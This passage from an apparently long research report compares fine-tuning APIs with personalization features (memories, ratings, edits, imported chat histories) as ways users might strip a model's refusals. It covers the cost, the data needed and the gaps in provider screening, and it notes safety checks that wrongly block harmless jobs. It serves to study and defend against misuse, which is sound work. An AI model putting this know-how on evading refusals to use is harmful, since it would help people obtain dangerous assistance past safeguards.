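OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?* describes a process for people with deactivated accounts who must prove that they meet the minimum age. The company usually validates the documents within a few hours and emails the result. This process is separate from verifying an API organization. A successful check shows that the user is old enough for the product, and gives no reason to relax refusals on topics such as pathogens.

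Personalization therefore requires less proof of identity than fine-tuning, but someone with a phone and a payment card can probably open either kind of account in an afternoon. Neither route generally requires users to show a legitimate need for help the model would refuse.

### A worked cost example

The provider charges for every pass through the training file, so a job with 100 examples of 500 tokens each comes to 150,000 training tokens over three passes. In this example, the customer then sends 1,000 requests over a month, each with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

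The table uses OpenAI's and Google Cloud's price lists from late 2026. OpenAI charges existing customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, then $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Google charges $10 per million training tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Using a tuned version of either costs 1.5 times the base price, for which the table uses the regional endpoint price. The Microsoft row assumes OpenAI's token prices and a hosting charge of $1.70 to $3.00 an hour, roughly the range at the start of 2026.

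| Option | Training | Hosting, 30 days | 1,000 requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, existing customers only | $3.75 | None | $7.50 | $11.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google | $1.50 | None | $8.66 | $10.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at Google | $0.45 | None | $1.44 | $1.89 |
| GPT-4.1 at Microsoft | $3.75 | $1,224–2,160 | $7.50 | $1,235–2,171 |
| ChatGPT with memory, free account | – | – | – | $0 |
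| ChatGPT Plus at its 2023 launch price | – | – | – | $20 |

At Google, the whole process costs about half as much as a month of ChatGPT Plus. Amazon's prices are in the same range. AWS News Feed's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) describes an example job that cost $2.18 and took 90 minutes, after which the customer paid the base model's normal price for each request. The 2023 experiment that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for under $0.20 was unusually cheap because it used only ten examples, but training on a hundred is still inexpensive.

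Hosting is the exception, because Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed model whether or not anybody uses it. In the example, hosting makes up about 99% of the bill. A customer who forgets about a deployment could owe roughly $600 to $1,100 before Microsoft deletes it after 15 days of inactivity. But the trained model remains in storage, so the customer can remove the deployment and restore it later, and eight hours of hosting costs only $14 to $24. Microsoft also has a cheaper developer tier, which *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* (davevoutila, 2025) presents as an answer to customers' complaints about the cost of experimenting. The hourly charge therefore deters people who want a permanently available private model much more than people who want a few answers.

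### Time and the loss of an account

The fee is only part of what an attempt costs. A fuller estimate is

$$C = f + wt + qL$$

where $f$ is the fee, $t$ the hours of work, $w$ the value of an hour, $q$ the chance of losing the account and $L$ what that loss would cost the user. Take the Gemini 3.5 Flash job above. If writing each of the 100 examples takes five minutes, the file takes a little over eight hours. With $w$ at $20 an hour, $q$ at 5% and $L$ at $1,000, the total comes to about $227, and the fee makes up less than 5% of it. All the figures except the fee are illustrative, but the fee would stay a small part of the total under most reasonable assumptions.

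Training itself adds little work. Microsoft expects a job to take minutes to hours, sometimes after a wait in a queue. If the result is disappointing, the customer has to revise the file and pay for another run. With personalization, a user who can edit a memory or profile directly can see the effect without a training step. Building up a history through conversation takes longer and depends on what the provider's system stores. Either way, trying again takes more time but is free.

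How much a user would lose with the account varies widely. A free ChatGPT account opened last week is worth almost nothing to its owner, while one with years of conversations, files and useful memories may be worth a lot. An Azure account could contain only the fine-tuning job, or it could host an employer's website, in which case the user might also be fired for losing it.

OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new organizations, so an organization that loses access can't simply open another account. The limit of one verification per person has a similar effect on access to restricted products. Identity checks may protect safeguards mainly in this way. A verified person can still attempt misuse, but losing an account is much more serious when they can't easily get another.

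Providers don't publish how often they catch attempts to weaken refusals on either route, so there is no good estimate of $q$. The value of $q$ also depends on what the user does with the changed model, because someone who keeps their account through the training or memory-building may still lose it after sending the harmful requests.

### Authorization instead of learned preference

Some people have good reasons to ask for help that a provider refuses to the public. For example, a researcher developing a diagnostic test may need details about a dangerous virus. With either personalization or fine-tuning, a model might start to give that help because of what a user told it or uploaded, without anyone checking what work the user does.

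Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, propose making the check a condition. Let $R_G$ be the requests that the general safety rules allow, and $R_U$ the requests that are legitimate for a particular user. The model should answer a request $x$ only if

$$x \in R_U$$

The requests in $R_U$ but not in $R_G$ are newly available to that user. $R_U$ can also exclude some requests in $R_G$ if the user needs stricter rules than the public. The provider checks the user's credentials, then relaxes refusals only in the fields those credentials cover. In such a system, nothing in the user's messages, memories or ratings should enlarge $R_U$.

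The provider trains a small adapter for each sensitive field and keeps them on its own servers. When an authorized user sends a request, the provider loads the adapters that match the user's verified permissions. The user can call the model but never receives an adapter. Ten fields give 1,024 combinations of permissions, but the provider needs only ten adapters because it can combine them.

Tan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with expert-level questions on chemical, biological and computer security, and with general harmful requests on subjects such as violence and hate. The table shows how often the model refused.

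| Authorized field | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Refusals in the authorized field almost disappeared, and scores on general ability fell by about one point at most. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples is much less selective, since it also weakens refusals on subjects that are not in the training file.

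However, the separation between fields isn't clean enough to rely on by itself. When Tan and colleagues authorized chemistry, the share of biology questions the model didn't refuse rose from about 7% to 25%. Authorizing cybersecurity raised the share for general harmful requests from under 1% to 15%. An earlier method did worse, failing to refuse 54% of biology questions when chemistry was authorized. A provider using the new method would still need separate filters to enforce the limits, and would have to test adapters in combination as well as individually.

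Companies already restrict access more simply by selling separate models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, to approved customers. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model, under programs called Trusted Access. Rosalind costs the same per token as the general model GPT-6 Astra, and Cyber costs twice as much. OpenAI offers the Rosalind models to "eligible organizations", so paying isn't enough to get them. Passing OpenAI's identity check may not be enough either, because some programs require a separate review, and approval for one product doesn't automatically carry over to another.

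Verified authorization gives a provider better evidence about a user than a stored memory does. Anyone can tell an assistant that they are a virologist, but a credential confirmed by a laboratory is much harder for someone with a harmful purpose to obtain. The credential still doesn't prove what its holder will do with an answer, and a colleague or thief might use the account.

The checks also burden honest users. An independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and some professionals won't want to send identity documents to an AI company. A process that is slow or shuts out too many of these people gives them a reason to look for ways around refusals. If the process works well, professionals will have less need to do this, so a provider can treat unauthorized attempts to remove refusals with more suspicion.

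## Data volume, format and who writes the answers

A fine-tuning job can start with ten examples, and some personalization methods adapt to a new user from fewer than ten choices, so the number of examples is a poor guide to how much control each route gives a user over refusals. Who writes the answers matters more. A fine-tuning customer usually supplies the text that the model learns to produce, whereas in most personalization the model writes the answers and the user only reacts to them.

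### What a fine-tuning customer submits

For supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a JSONL file in which each line contains a prompt and the response the model should give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises customers to start with 50 well-made ones. If those have no effect, it suggests rethinking the task before adding more.

Microsoft has the same minimum but warns that ten examples aren't enough to influence responses noticeably, and it recommends hundreds or thousands. This advice is for customers who want to teach a model a task, so it can be consistent with the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A model that can already answer a harmful request only has to stop refusing. The ten-example minimum therefore doesn't prevent customers from removing refusals, and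 if it were raised to 100, a determined customer could write the examples in about a day.

The answers can come from sources other than the model being trained. OpenAI suggests using historical records, experts' answers or the output of a larger model. The customer decides what each answer contains, even if they don't write every word.

Preference pairs give the customer the same control. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, each line has a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred one, and the customer supplies all three. Together AI's *Preference tuning* describes the same format. The preferred answer can be one the model would never give on its own. OpenAI also lets the customer set $\beta$, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, anywhere from 0 to 2. In a personalization pipeline, the provider would normally choose that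 setting.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model trains on answers it writes itself. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, which is a rule, program or model that scores responses. The platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* requires the last message in each example to be the user's, so no example ends with an answer for the model to copy. The customer can include a reference answer, but it only affects the score. The grader compares it with the model's answer, and OpenAI's graders can give partial credit for a near match.

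This takes some control away from the customer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that the method can't improve a model on a task where its success rate is 0%. A user who rates a chatbot's responses faces the same obstacle, but the customer can use a grader to score far more responses than a person would read. OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred prompts and accepts up to 50,000.

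### What a personalized product learns from

Stored memories need the least data. PS-Bench raised harmful-response rates by adding only three memories to each request. The user may write a memory directly, or a model may write it from what the user said. Either way, the memory goes into the model's input, and the model still writes the answer. The user can therefore give the model a reason to comply, but can't write a compliant answer for it to be trained on.

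A rating adds very little information to a response the model wrote. A thumbs-down on a refusal shows that the user disliked it but doesn't supply a replacement. A choice between two responses also adds little, since the model wrote both.

Corrections during a conversation are harder to classify. *UPSHIFT* (2026) personalizes a model without changing its weights, using the follow-up messages in which people ask for a better response. It assumes that, on average,

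$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x_0) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x_0)\big] > 0$$

where $x_0$ is the original request, $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the responses before and after the correction, and $R_u$ is the user's satisfaction. The method looks for a consistent shift in the model's hidden states across many such corrections. The model writes both responses, but the user's message influences the second one. A user who talked the model out of refusing might therefore leave a trace that affects later conversations. Combining many corrections would dilute a single success, though not a long series of them.

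Some systems keep the user's own wording. *Promptile* (2026) suggests fragments for a user's prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects or revises them, and saves revised versions for reuse in similar situations. These fragments are parts of requests, so they resemble stored memories more than the answers in training data.

In chat history, the user writes the requests and the model writes the replies. In much of the research on per-user adapters, however, the adapters are trained on text the users wrote themselves, such as headlines. An adapter trained on the assistant's half of a chat log would mostly learn from replies that the shared model's safeguards had already allowed.

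### A limit on what users can reward

Users who only choose between the model's responses can't reward an answer it never gives. If it sometimes gives the answer, they have to wait for it to appear. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability $p$, and the product shows two independent responses. The chance of getting one refusal and one compliant answer is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The user can directly choose compliance over refusal only when a pair contains one of each. If both responses are refusals, the choice shows at most which one the user dislikes less.

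| Model complies | Share of mixed pairs | Expected in 30 pairs | Expected in 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5.4 | 54 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.6 |

At 1%, a user would get about six useful pairs from 300 requests, even if all 300 were harmful. Filters reduce the number further, because users can't choose an answer that the product has blocked.

Six pairs could still be enough if the user always picks compliance, since random choices would favor it six times out of six only once in 64 tries. Ordinary choices are much noisier. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that an average user picks a response with a perfect accuracy score over a similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time, and it would take roughly 200 choices to distinguish a preference that weak from chance. The need for mixed pairs, with one compliant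 response and one refusal, is therefore a strong limit for a model that complies one time in a thousand, where collecting six would take about 3,000 comparisons. It is a much weaker limit for a model that complies one time in a hundred.

A similar limit applies when the provider trains a model on the learned reward. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound, within its framework, on the number of responses an efficient algorithm must sample. The bound grows in proportion to a measure of how rarely the original model gives the desired responses, up to a cap that depends on $\beta$. If a response has a probability of 1%, the algorithm needs about 100 samples to see it once.

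Neither limit is a guarantee. A reward model might learn from low ratings that the user dislikes refusals, and then give high scores to compliant answers the user has never seen. Choices about harmless requests can also have side effects, as with the reward for elaborate answers discussed earlier. The provider can at least decide which requests to ask about. The system built by Shenfeld and colleagues selects each prompt itself and generates two responses that should reveal the most about the user's preferences. If it never selects a harmful prompt, the user gets no mixed pairs.

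### Why edits and imports remove the limit

An edit lets the user replace the model's answer with their own. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies data of the form $(x, y, y')$, where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the model's response and $y'$ is the user's edited version. A provider can use this data to train the model to produce $y'$, to prefer $y'$ over $y$, or to minimize the amount of editing users do.

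The first use has the same objective as a supervised fine-tuning job, so if a user deletes a refusal and types a compliant answer, the pipeline gains an example like a line in a harmful fine-tuning file. In the second use, the model writes only the rejected answer, so the user can still reward an answer the model would never have written. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because people edit to solve their own problems. That assumption may hold for careless users, but it doesn't protect against users who want to remove refusals.

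Their theory shows why authorship matters so much. When the provider trains directly on edits, the amount of data that suffices doesn't depend on how rarely the original model gave the desired answer. Some error can remain however much data there is, but it shrinks as users become more likely to write the ideal answer in full, and disappears if they always do. When the provider learns only from the cost of editing, the sufficient amount includes a term proportional to

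$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi_\star$ is the user's ideal one. Treat compliance as a single option, and suppose that the original complies with probability $p$ and the ideal always does. The expression then equals $p \times (1/p)^2 = 1/p$, which is 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Writing the answer avoids that penalty.

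Experiments by Misra and colleagues support the same conclusion for style, though they didn't test refusals. Their model learned far more from finished answers than from the same number of partly corrected ones. A language model played users with hidden preferences about summaries. One simulated user fixed everything it disliked in a response, and another fixed only some of it. Both produced 20,000 examples. Training on the complete edits reduced the average amount of editing, relative to response length, from 0.95 to 0.54, while training on the partial edits reduced it only to 0.93. The difference was smaller for emails, but tests with a second simulated user showed the same overall pattern.

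Imported histories remove the limit in another way. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload a full chat history from a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a similar feature for memories, and its *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells the user to paste the text into Claude's memory settings. The receiving company has no logs of what the other model wrote, so it can't assume that the assistant's side of an imported conversation is genuine.

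Both companies describe the imports as context for the assistant, so for now they carry the same partial risk as stored memories. The risk would grow if a provider trained personal adapters on the same histories, because users could then choose both the prompts and the answers in the training data, much as they can with a fine-tuning API. Such a pipeline would need comparable screening.

Providers can avoid this by recording where each piece of text came from. A cautious design would train personal weights only on responses in the provider's own logs and use imported text only as context. Edits are harder to handle because discarding them all would make personalization worse for honest users. A provider could exclude edits that replace a refusal while still learning from edits to tone or layout. It could also learn a style preference from an edit and discard the edited answer.

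### How much data personalization needs

How much data a personalization system needs from a new user depends mainly on how much it learns from other users. Dong and colleagues tested new users with 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs each. A method that had learned from other people how to interpret a few choices came close to the accuracy of individual reward models trained on about 100,000 samples. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user worked barely better than using one model for everyone. Individual models, which need much more data, also became worse at judging safety in some of the tests.

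Methods with shared reward functions, such as the one by Bose and colleagues, need less data because they fit only a few weights for each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues use 10 to 20 choices, about one twenty-fifth of what a separate model needs for the same performance. Selecting the questions carefully helps, since 15 selected pairs were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use as little data as one pair. Their system, VRF, represents a user as a region in a space of preferences, and the region is large when the system is uncertain. VRF then weights several shared patterns by how close the user is to each.

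| Method | Examples from one user | Who writes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning at OpenAI | At least 10, with 50 advised | Customer |
| Fine-tuning with a grader at OpenAI | Dozens to a few hundred advised | Model |
| VRF (Lee and colleagues) | 1–9 pairs tested | Model |
| Weights over shared functions (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 10–20 pairs | Model |
| Learning from other users' choices (Dong and colleagues) | 30–300 pairs tested | Model |
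| Training on edits (Misra and colleagues) | 10,000–20,000 edits tested | Model, then user |

Learning from very few examples per person worked less well on real people than on simulated users. VRF predicted 95.1% of the choices of new simulated users, compared with 90.5% for a single model trained on everyone. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, it predicted 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the single model. People in PRISM had only 5.7 conversations on average, so a method that needs hundreds of pairs from each person would not have worked there.

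Pooling also reduces the user's control. A few choices are enough because they only place the user among patterns that the system learned from other people. VRF restricts its weights as Bose and colleagues do, so no user can get a reward that favors compliance unless one of the shared patterns already favors it. If one does, a handful of choices might be enough to select it. For a provider, what the shared patterns reward therefore matters more than how many choices each user makes.

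### How long each route takes

A customer with an eligible account could write a small dataset and fine-tune a private model on it in an afternoon. At five minutes per example, ten examples take 50 minutes to write. OpenAI's documentation shows a small sample job that finished about 15 minutes after it was created, although larger jobs can take hours and jobs with graders tend to be slower.

Stored context can be even faster. Anthropic advertises that its memory import takes less than a minute, but Google warns that transferring a full chat history may take up to a day.

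For learned preferences, the delay comes from collecting feedback. Lee and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds to compute a user's weights with VRF and 83 to 114 milliseconds with methods that fit them by gradient descent, not counting the time the model takes to process the user's choices. For a million users, that adds up to ten minutes with VRF and more than 30 hours with the slowest method, which matters to the provider but not to any one user. Somebody who answers 15 questions during sign-up could have a personalized assistant within minutes. If the product showed one comparison a day, collecting 300 would take about ten months. If the model complied with 1% of harmful requests, a user trying to reward compliance would have to send one every day for those ten months to get about six chances to choose a compliant answer.

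## Where the screening sits

A fine-tuning customer submits all the data at once and then waits. The provider can therefore inspect the file before training and test the model before releasing it. A personalized product takes in data one message at a time and adapts during use, so most of its checks apply to individual messages and answers.

### Microsoft's two gates

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Azure first checks the training data for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer gets a message naming the types it found.

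The second check comes after training. An automated tester holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content of the same four types. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes the company's general testing tool, in which one GPT-4o model sends adversarial requests to an application and another rates the risk of the answers from very low to high. The check on fine-tuned models uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works in a similar way.

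Customers can't change the thresholds for either check, even if they have set up their own content filters. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that either check blocks.

The description of the two gates names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's newer fine-tuning guide also covers GPT-4.1 and still requires a safety evaluation before a customer can deploy a partly trained model from a paused job.

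### OpenAI's file screen and safety tests

OpenAI automatically screens fine-tuning files when a job starts, not when the customer uploads them. The screen covers both training and test data, and once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting again. OpenAI describes the screen in its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, but supervised jobs can fail at the same stage.

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts, instructions for self-harm, threats, hate, propaganda, sensitive data and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category. OpenAI also screens snapshots from paused reinforcement jobs for safety. Customers can see which categories the model failed, and OpenAI suggests using these results to improve the training data. The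 results also give feedback to someone trying to remove the model's refusals.

Screening examples one at a time misses harm that shows only in the whole dataset or the trained model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes attacks that basic dataset moderation can't detect.

Testing the finished model is therefore the more important check. It can also catch the accidental refusal loss that sometimes follows training on harmless data, which inspecting the file would not reveal. But how much it catches depends on thresholds that neither company's documentation gives. Suppose a test asks 50 questions in a category and blocks the model if more than five answers are harmful. A model that answers harmfully 20% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing, while one that does so 10% of the time would have a 62% chance. Such a test would easily catch the near-total refusal loss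 that Qi and colleagues produced in 2023, but could miss a moderate loss.

### Harmless jobs that fail

Developers often complain on OpenAI's forum that the company's checks block harmless work. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread from August 2025, a developer ran every training example through OpenAI's free moderation tool. The tool flagged hardly any of them, but the fine-tuning service rejected the file.

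The error message in that thread gives two possible reasons: too many examples break OpenAI's policies, or the file is meant to make the model produce outputs that do. The second reason concerns what the file would teach, so the screen apparently does more than the public tool. Allowing some flagged examples also makes sense statistically, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless example in 1,000 would flag at least one in 63% of harmless files with 1,000 examples. Rejecting a file for a single flag would block most customers with large datasets.

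Another developer reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. The moderation tool flagged nothing in it, even at a very low threshold. OpenAI may screen more strictly for newer models, but the developer got no explanation.

The test after training also fails harmless jobs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings. The first model had passed and the new one failed, even though the data only taught the model to plan data analyses. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, the refusal test itself crashed, and several customers with harmless data couldn't get their models. Replies in both threads announced a fix, but some customers later reported the same crash. OpenAI's forum also has a thread from May 2026 about the test failing again on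 two models.

A failed fine-tuning job can alarm a customer even when there is no charge for it. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained in 2026 that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment. The data was for a specialized programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. OpenAI's support bot replied that the company hadn't charged for the failed job. By then, the customer had spent a week trying to run another job, which was stuck at file validation.

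These threads don't show how common false alarms are, because people post on a support forum when something goes wrong and outsiders can't inspect their files. But a test with many categories has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, and the failures were independent, about 12% of harmless models would fail at least one.

### Checks in a personalized product

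The table compares the points where a provider can intervene. Italics mark checks a provider could add, and the other checks appear in company documentation.

| Stage | Fine-tuning job | Stored memories | Weights trained for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sends data | File screen | Request classifiers | Request classifiers |
| System stores it | – | *Check on each memory* | *Check on ratings and edits* |
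| Weights change | Test of the finished model | – | *Test of each update* |
| Model answers | Content filters | Response checks | Response checks |

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company assigns a risk level to each request that a developer's product sends to GPT-5 or a later model. An organization that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model.

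Developers can attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI may hold back an answer to a suspicious user while it runs more checks. If the answer fails those checks, the user sees none of it. OpenAI currently aims these restrictions at risky biological and chemical activity, so they don't cover everything the model should refuse.

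These checks still apply when memories have weakened the model's own refusals, so a user who wants restricted help has to get past the checks on every request.

A click on a rating button contains no text to classify, so a check on feedback has to consider the rated answer, whether the rating was positive or negative, and how the system will use the rating. Testing per-user weights will mostly matter for future designs.

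### What a conversation filter can't judge

Providers' existing moderation tools were designed for a different purpose than screening the feedback in a personalization pipeline, though providers might be tempted to use them for it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model whose main purpose is to help developers protect their users and applications. The model takes text or images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harmful content.

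Its accuracy varies by type of content. On a measure where a perfect classifier scores 1, it scores 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Even a perfect version would only detect whether content is harmful, and wouldn't predict what a model would learn from it.

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to a polite refusal. A moderation tool would rightly pass the refusal because the text is harmless, but a system that trains on the rating may learn that this user dislikes refusals. If each such rating raised the log-odds of compliance by 0.05 and the effects added up, the first would move a model that complies 1% of the time to 1.05%, and 100 would move it to 60%. Real training wouldn't be so regular, but the example shows how a filter could pass every message correctly and still miss the cumulative change in the model's behavior.

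To find out how the feedback changed the model, the provider has to test the updated version on harmful requests, as Microsoft and OpenAI do after a fine-tuning job. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the provider has to repeat the tests after every update. Doing this for each user is expensive. With a million users, weekly updates and 500 test requests per update, the provider would have to generate and grade 500 million answers a week.

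Providers could avoid much of this work by letting users reweight only shared functions that have already passed a safety test. They could also use the training-time defenses developed for fine-tuning, then test a sample of personalized models and any whose weights have changed by an unusually large amount.

### Deciding whether to write a memory

With stored context, a provider can check each memory before saving it. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built a system that does this. They designed it to stop outsiders from planting false preferences through documents and tools, so it addresses a different threat from a user steering their own memory. It works as follows:

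1. A small language model reads each new message, document or tool result and extracts any claim about the user's preferences. It notes how widely the claim applies, how long it should last and where it came from. About seven in ten items contain no such claim.
2. A gate compares the claim with the user's history and chooses one of six actions. It can keep the existing belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, revise it, quarantine the claim or ask the user.
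3. The system files accepted claims in one of three layers. At the base rates, confidence in a claim halves in about 69 days for stable traits, a week for preferences tied to a project and a day and a half for passing goals.
4. When the user makes a request, the model writes eight drafts, and the system selects one.

Quarantine means the system keeps a claim but doesn't let the model retrieve it. If no further evidence arrives within about 14 days, the system drops the claim.

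The final step matters most for refusals. The system selects the draft $y$ that maximizes

$$w_p\, r_p(y) - w_s\, r_s(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_s(y) \le \tau$$

where $r_p$ measures how well the draft suits the user and $r_s$ is a risk score from a separate classifier that never sees the memories. Nothing in memory can change the limit $\tau$. If every draft exceeds it, the system refuses.

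Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 synthetic histories, using two models with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often a planted claim changed an answer, and how often the system followed a genuine change of preference, answered a harmful request, or refused a harmless one.

| System | Planted claims that worked | Genuine updates followed | Harmful-response rate | Harmless requests refused |
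|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Favor recent memories | 51.6% | 85.7% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| Accept updates only from the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| CAPTURE without the gate | 33.5% | 81.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| CAPTURE without the risk limit | 12.5% | 87.5% | 23.0% | 4.8% |

Removing the gate nearly triples the success rate of planted claims but barely affects the harmful-response rate. Removing the risk limit raises the harmful-response rate but has little effect on planted claims. So the gate protects the accuracy of the memory, while refusals depend mainly on the separate risk limit.

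The gate would probably help even less against the user considered here. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that looks only at where a claim came from and how recently the old belief was confirmed. If the rule accepts a share $F$ of planted claims and rejects a share $R$ of genuine ones, then against the worst-case attacker

$$F + R \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an attacker can achieve between planted and genuine claims on those two features. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker can't impersonate the user. When the attacker is the user, planted and genuine claims come through the same channel, and $\delta$ could be 0. A rule that rejects 10% of genuine updates would then accept at least 90% of planted ones. CAPTURE's gate also considers the wider history, but this user would have written much of that too.

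Hossain and colleagues found that 17.5% of planted claims worked when users themselves pasted in text that an outsider had written, compared with 7.0% when the claims were in documents the system retrieved. They don't claim to have solved the problem of slow, repeated changes, which look much like a real change of mind.

Even against outsiders, it is uncertain whether CAPTURE's gate is more secure than a simple rule that accepts updates only from the user's channel. An attacker who knew the system's weights succeeded 24.7% of the time against the gate and 22.1% against the simple rule, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers added planted claims to the histories of 40 real users, 12% of the claims worked against CAPTURE and 15% against the simple rule, with widely overlapping margins of error. CAPTURE's clearer advantage is that it follows more genuine updates, but it doesn't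 address changes to a model's weights.

A memory check meant to protect refusals would have to test whether a memory could later be used to justify a restricted request, regardless of who wrote the memory. This standard is hard to apply because a user's job or illness may be a possible justification as well as something a helpful assistant should remember. A provider may do better to store such facts but prevent them from influencing refusals, either with a fixed limit like CAPTURE's or with a reminder at answer time like the one Guo and colleagues tested.

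### Testing a memory feature before release

A provider can also test the whole feature once before releasing it. Anthropic began with a limited release of Claude's memory feature to business customers in September 2025. In *Bringing memory to teams at work*, the company acknowledged that memory raises new safety considerations and promised more testing before offering the feature more widely. It designed the feature for work settings and to avoid sensitive topics. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, which limits where each memory applies. Users can also edit the summary of what Claude remembers, so a check on new memories would have to cover both conversations and edits.

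Anthropic reported on that testing when it extended memory to individual subscribers in October. The company tested whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people bypass safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* also mentions tests for sycophancy and harmful conversations. The tests led to targeted adjustments, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Expands Claude Memory to Pro and Max Users*.

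These are the right risks to test for, and Anthropic evidently treats weakened safeguards as a possible side effect of memory. The statements are too general to show how much risk remained. The most useful figure would be Claude's harmful-response rate on the same requests with and without its own memory feature. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude with research memory systems, so their figures can't replace a test of the product.

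### The burden on honest users

Attempts to remove refusals are presumably rare among fine-tuning jobs, so even an accurate screen can block mostly honest customers. Suppose one job in 1,000 is such an attempt, and a screen catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would block 90 attempts and 1,998 honest jobs. About 96% of the blocked jobs would be honest, so a provider shouldn't close an account over one rejected file.

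A wrongly blocked customer isn't charged for training but can't use the model and may lose days of work. Mistakes in a personalized product are usually less serious. CAPTURE failed to follow 16.5% of genuine updates, but a user can state the preference again. It asks a clarifying question in about 8% of turns and adds about 2.5 seconds to each, which would annoy many people in everyday use. Account restrictions can do more damage. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual user's identifier, so a mistaken block could shut someone out of a product permanently.

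Many of the people most likely to trigger content checks have good reasons to handle harmful material. A psychiatrist's notes will mention self-harm, and a company that builds a classifier for violent content needs violent examples to train it. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organization building such a classifier. Microsoft had already approved it to modify the content filters on its deployed models for the same need, but the data check still rejected its file for violence. Removing the flagged examples would have defeated the purpose of the classifier. Providers could avoid this by applying a verified customer's approval at every stage, but only for the type of content the customer's work requires.

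## What the developer can see

A fine-tuning job leaves records and a model to test, while personalization leaves a long series of small changes mixed in with everything else the user does. In either case, a provider can look for refusal loss by sending harmful requests to the changed system and counting how many it answers. But personalization requires far more tests and leaves weaker evidence of the user's intent.

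### The records each route leaves

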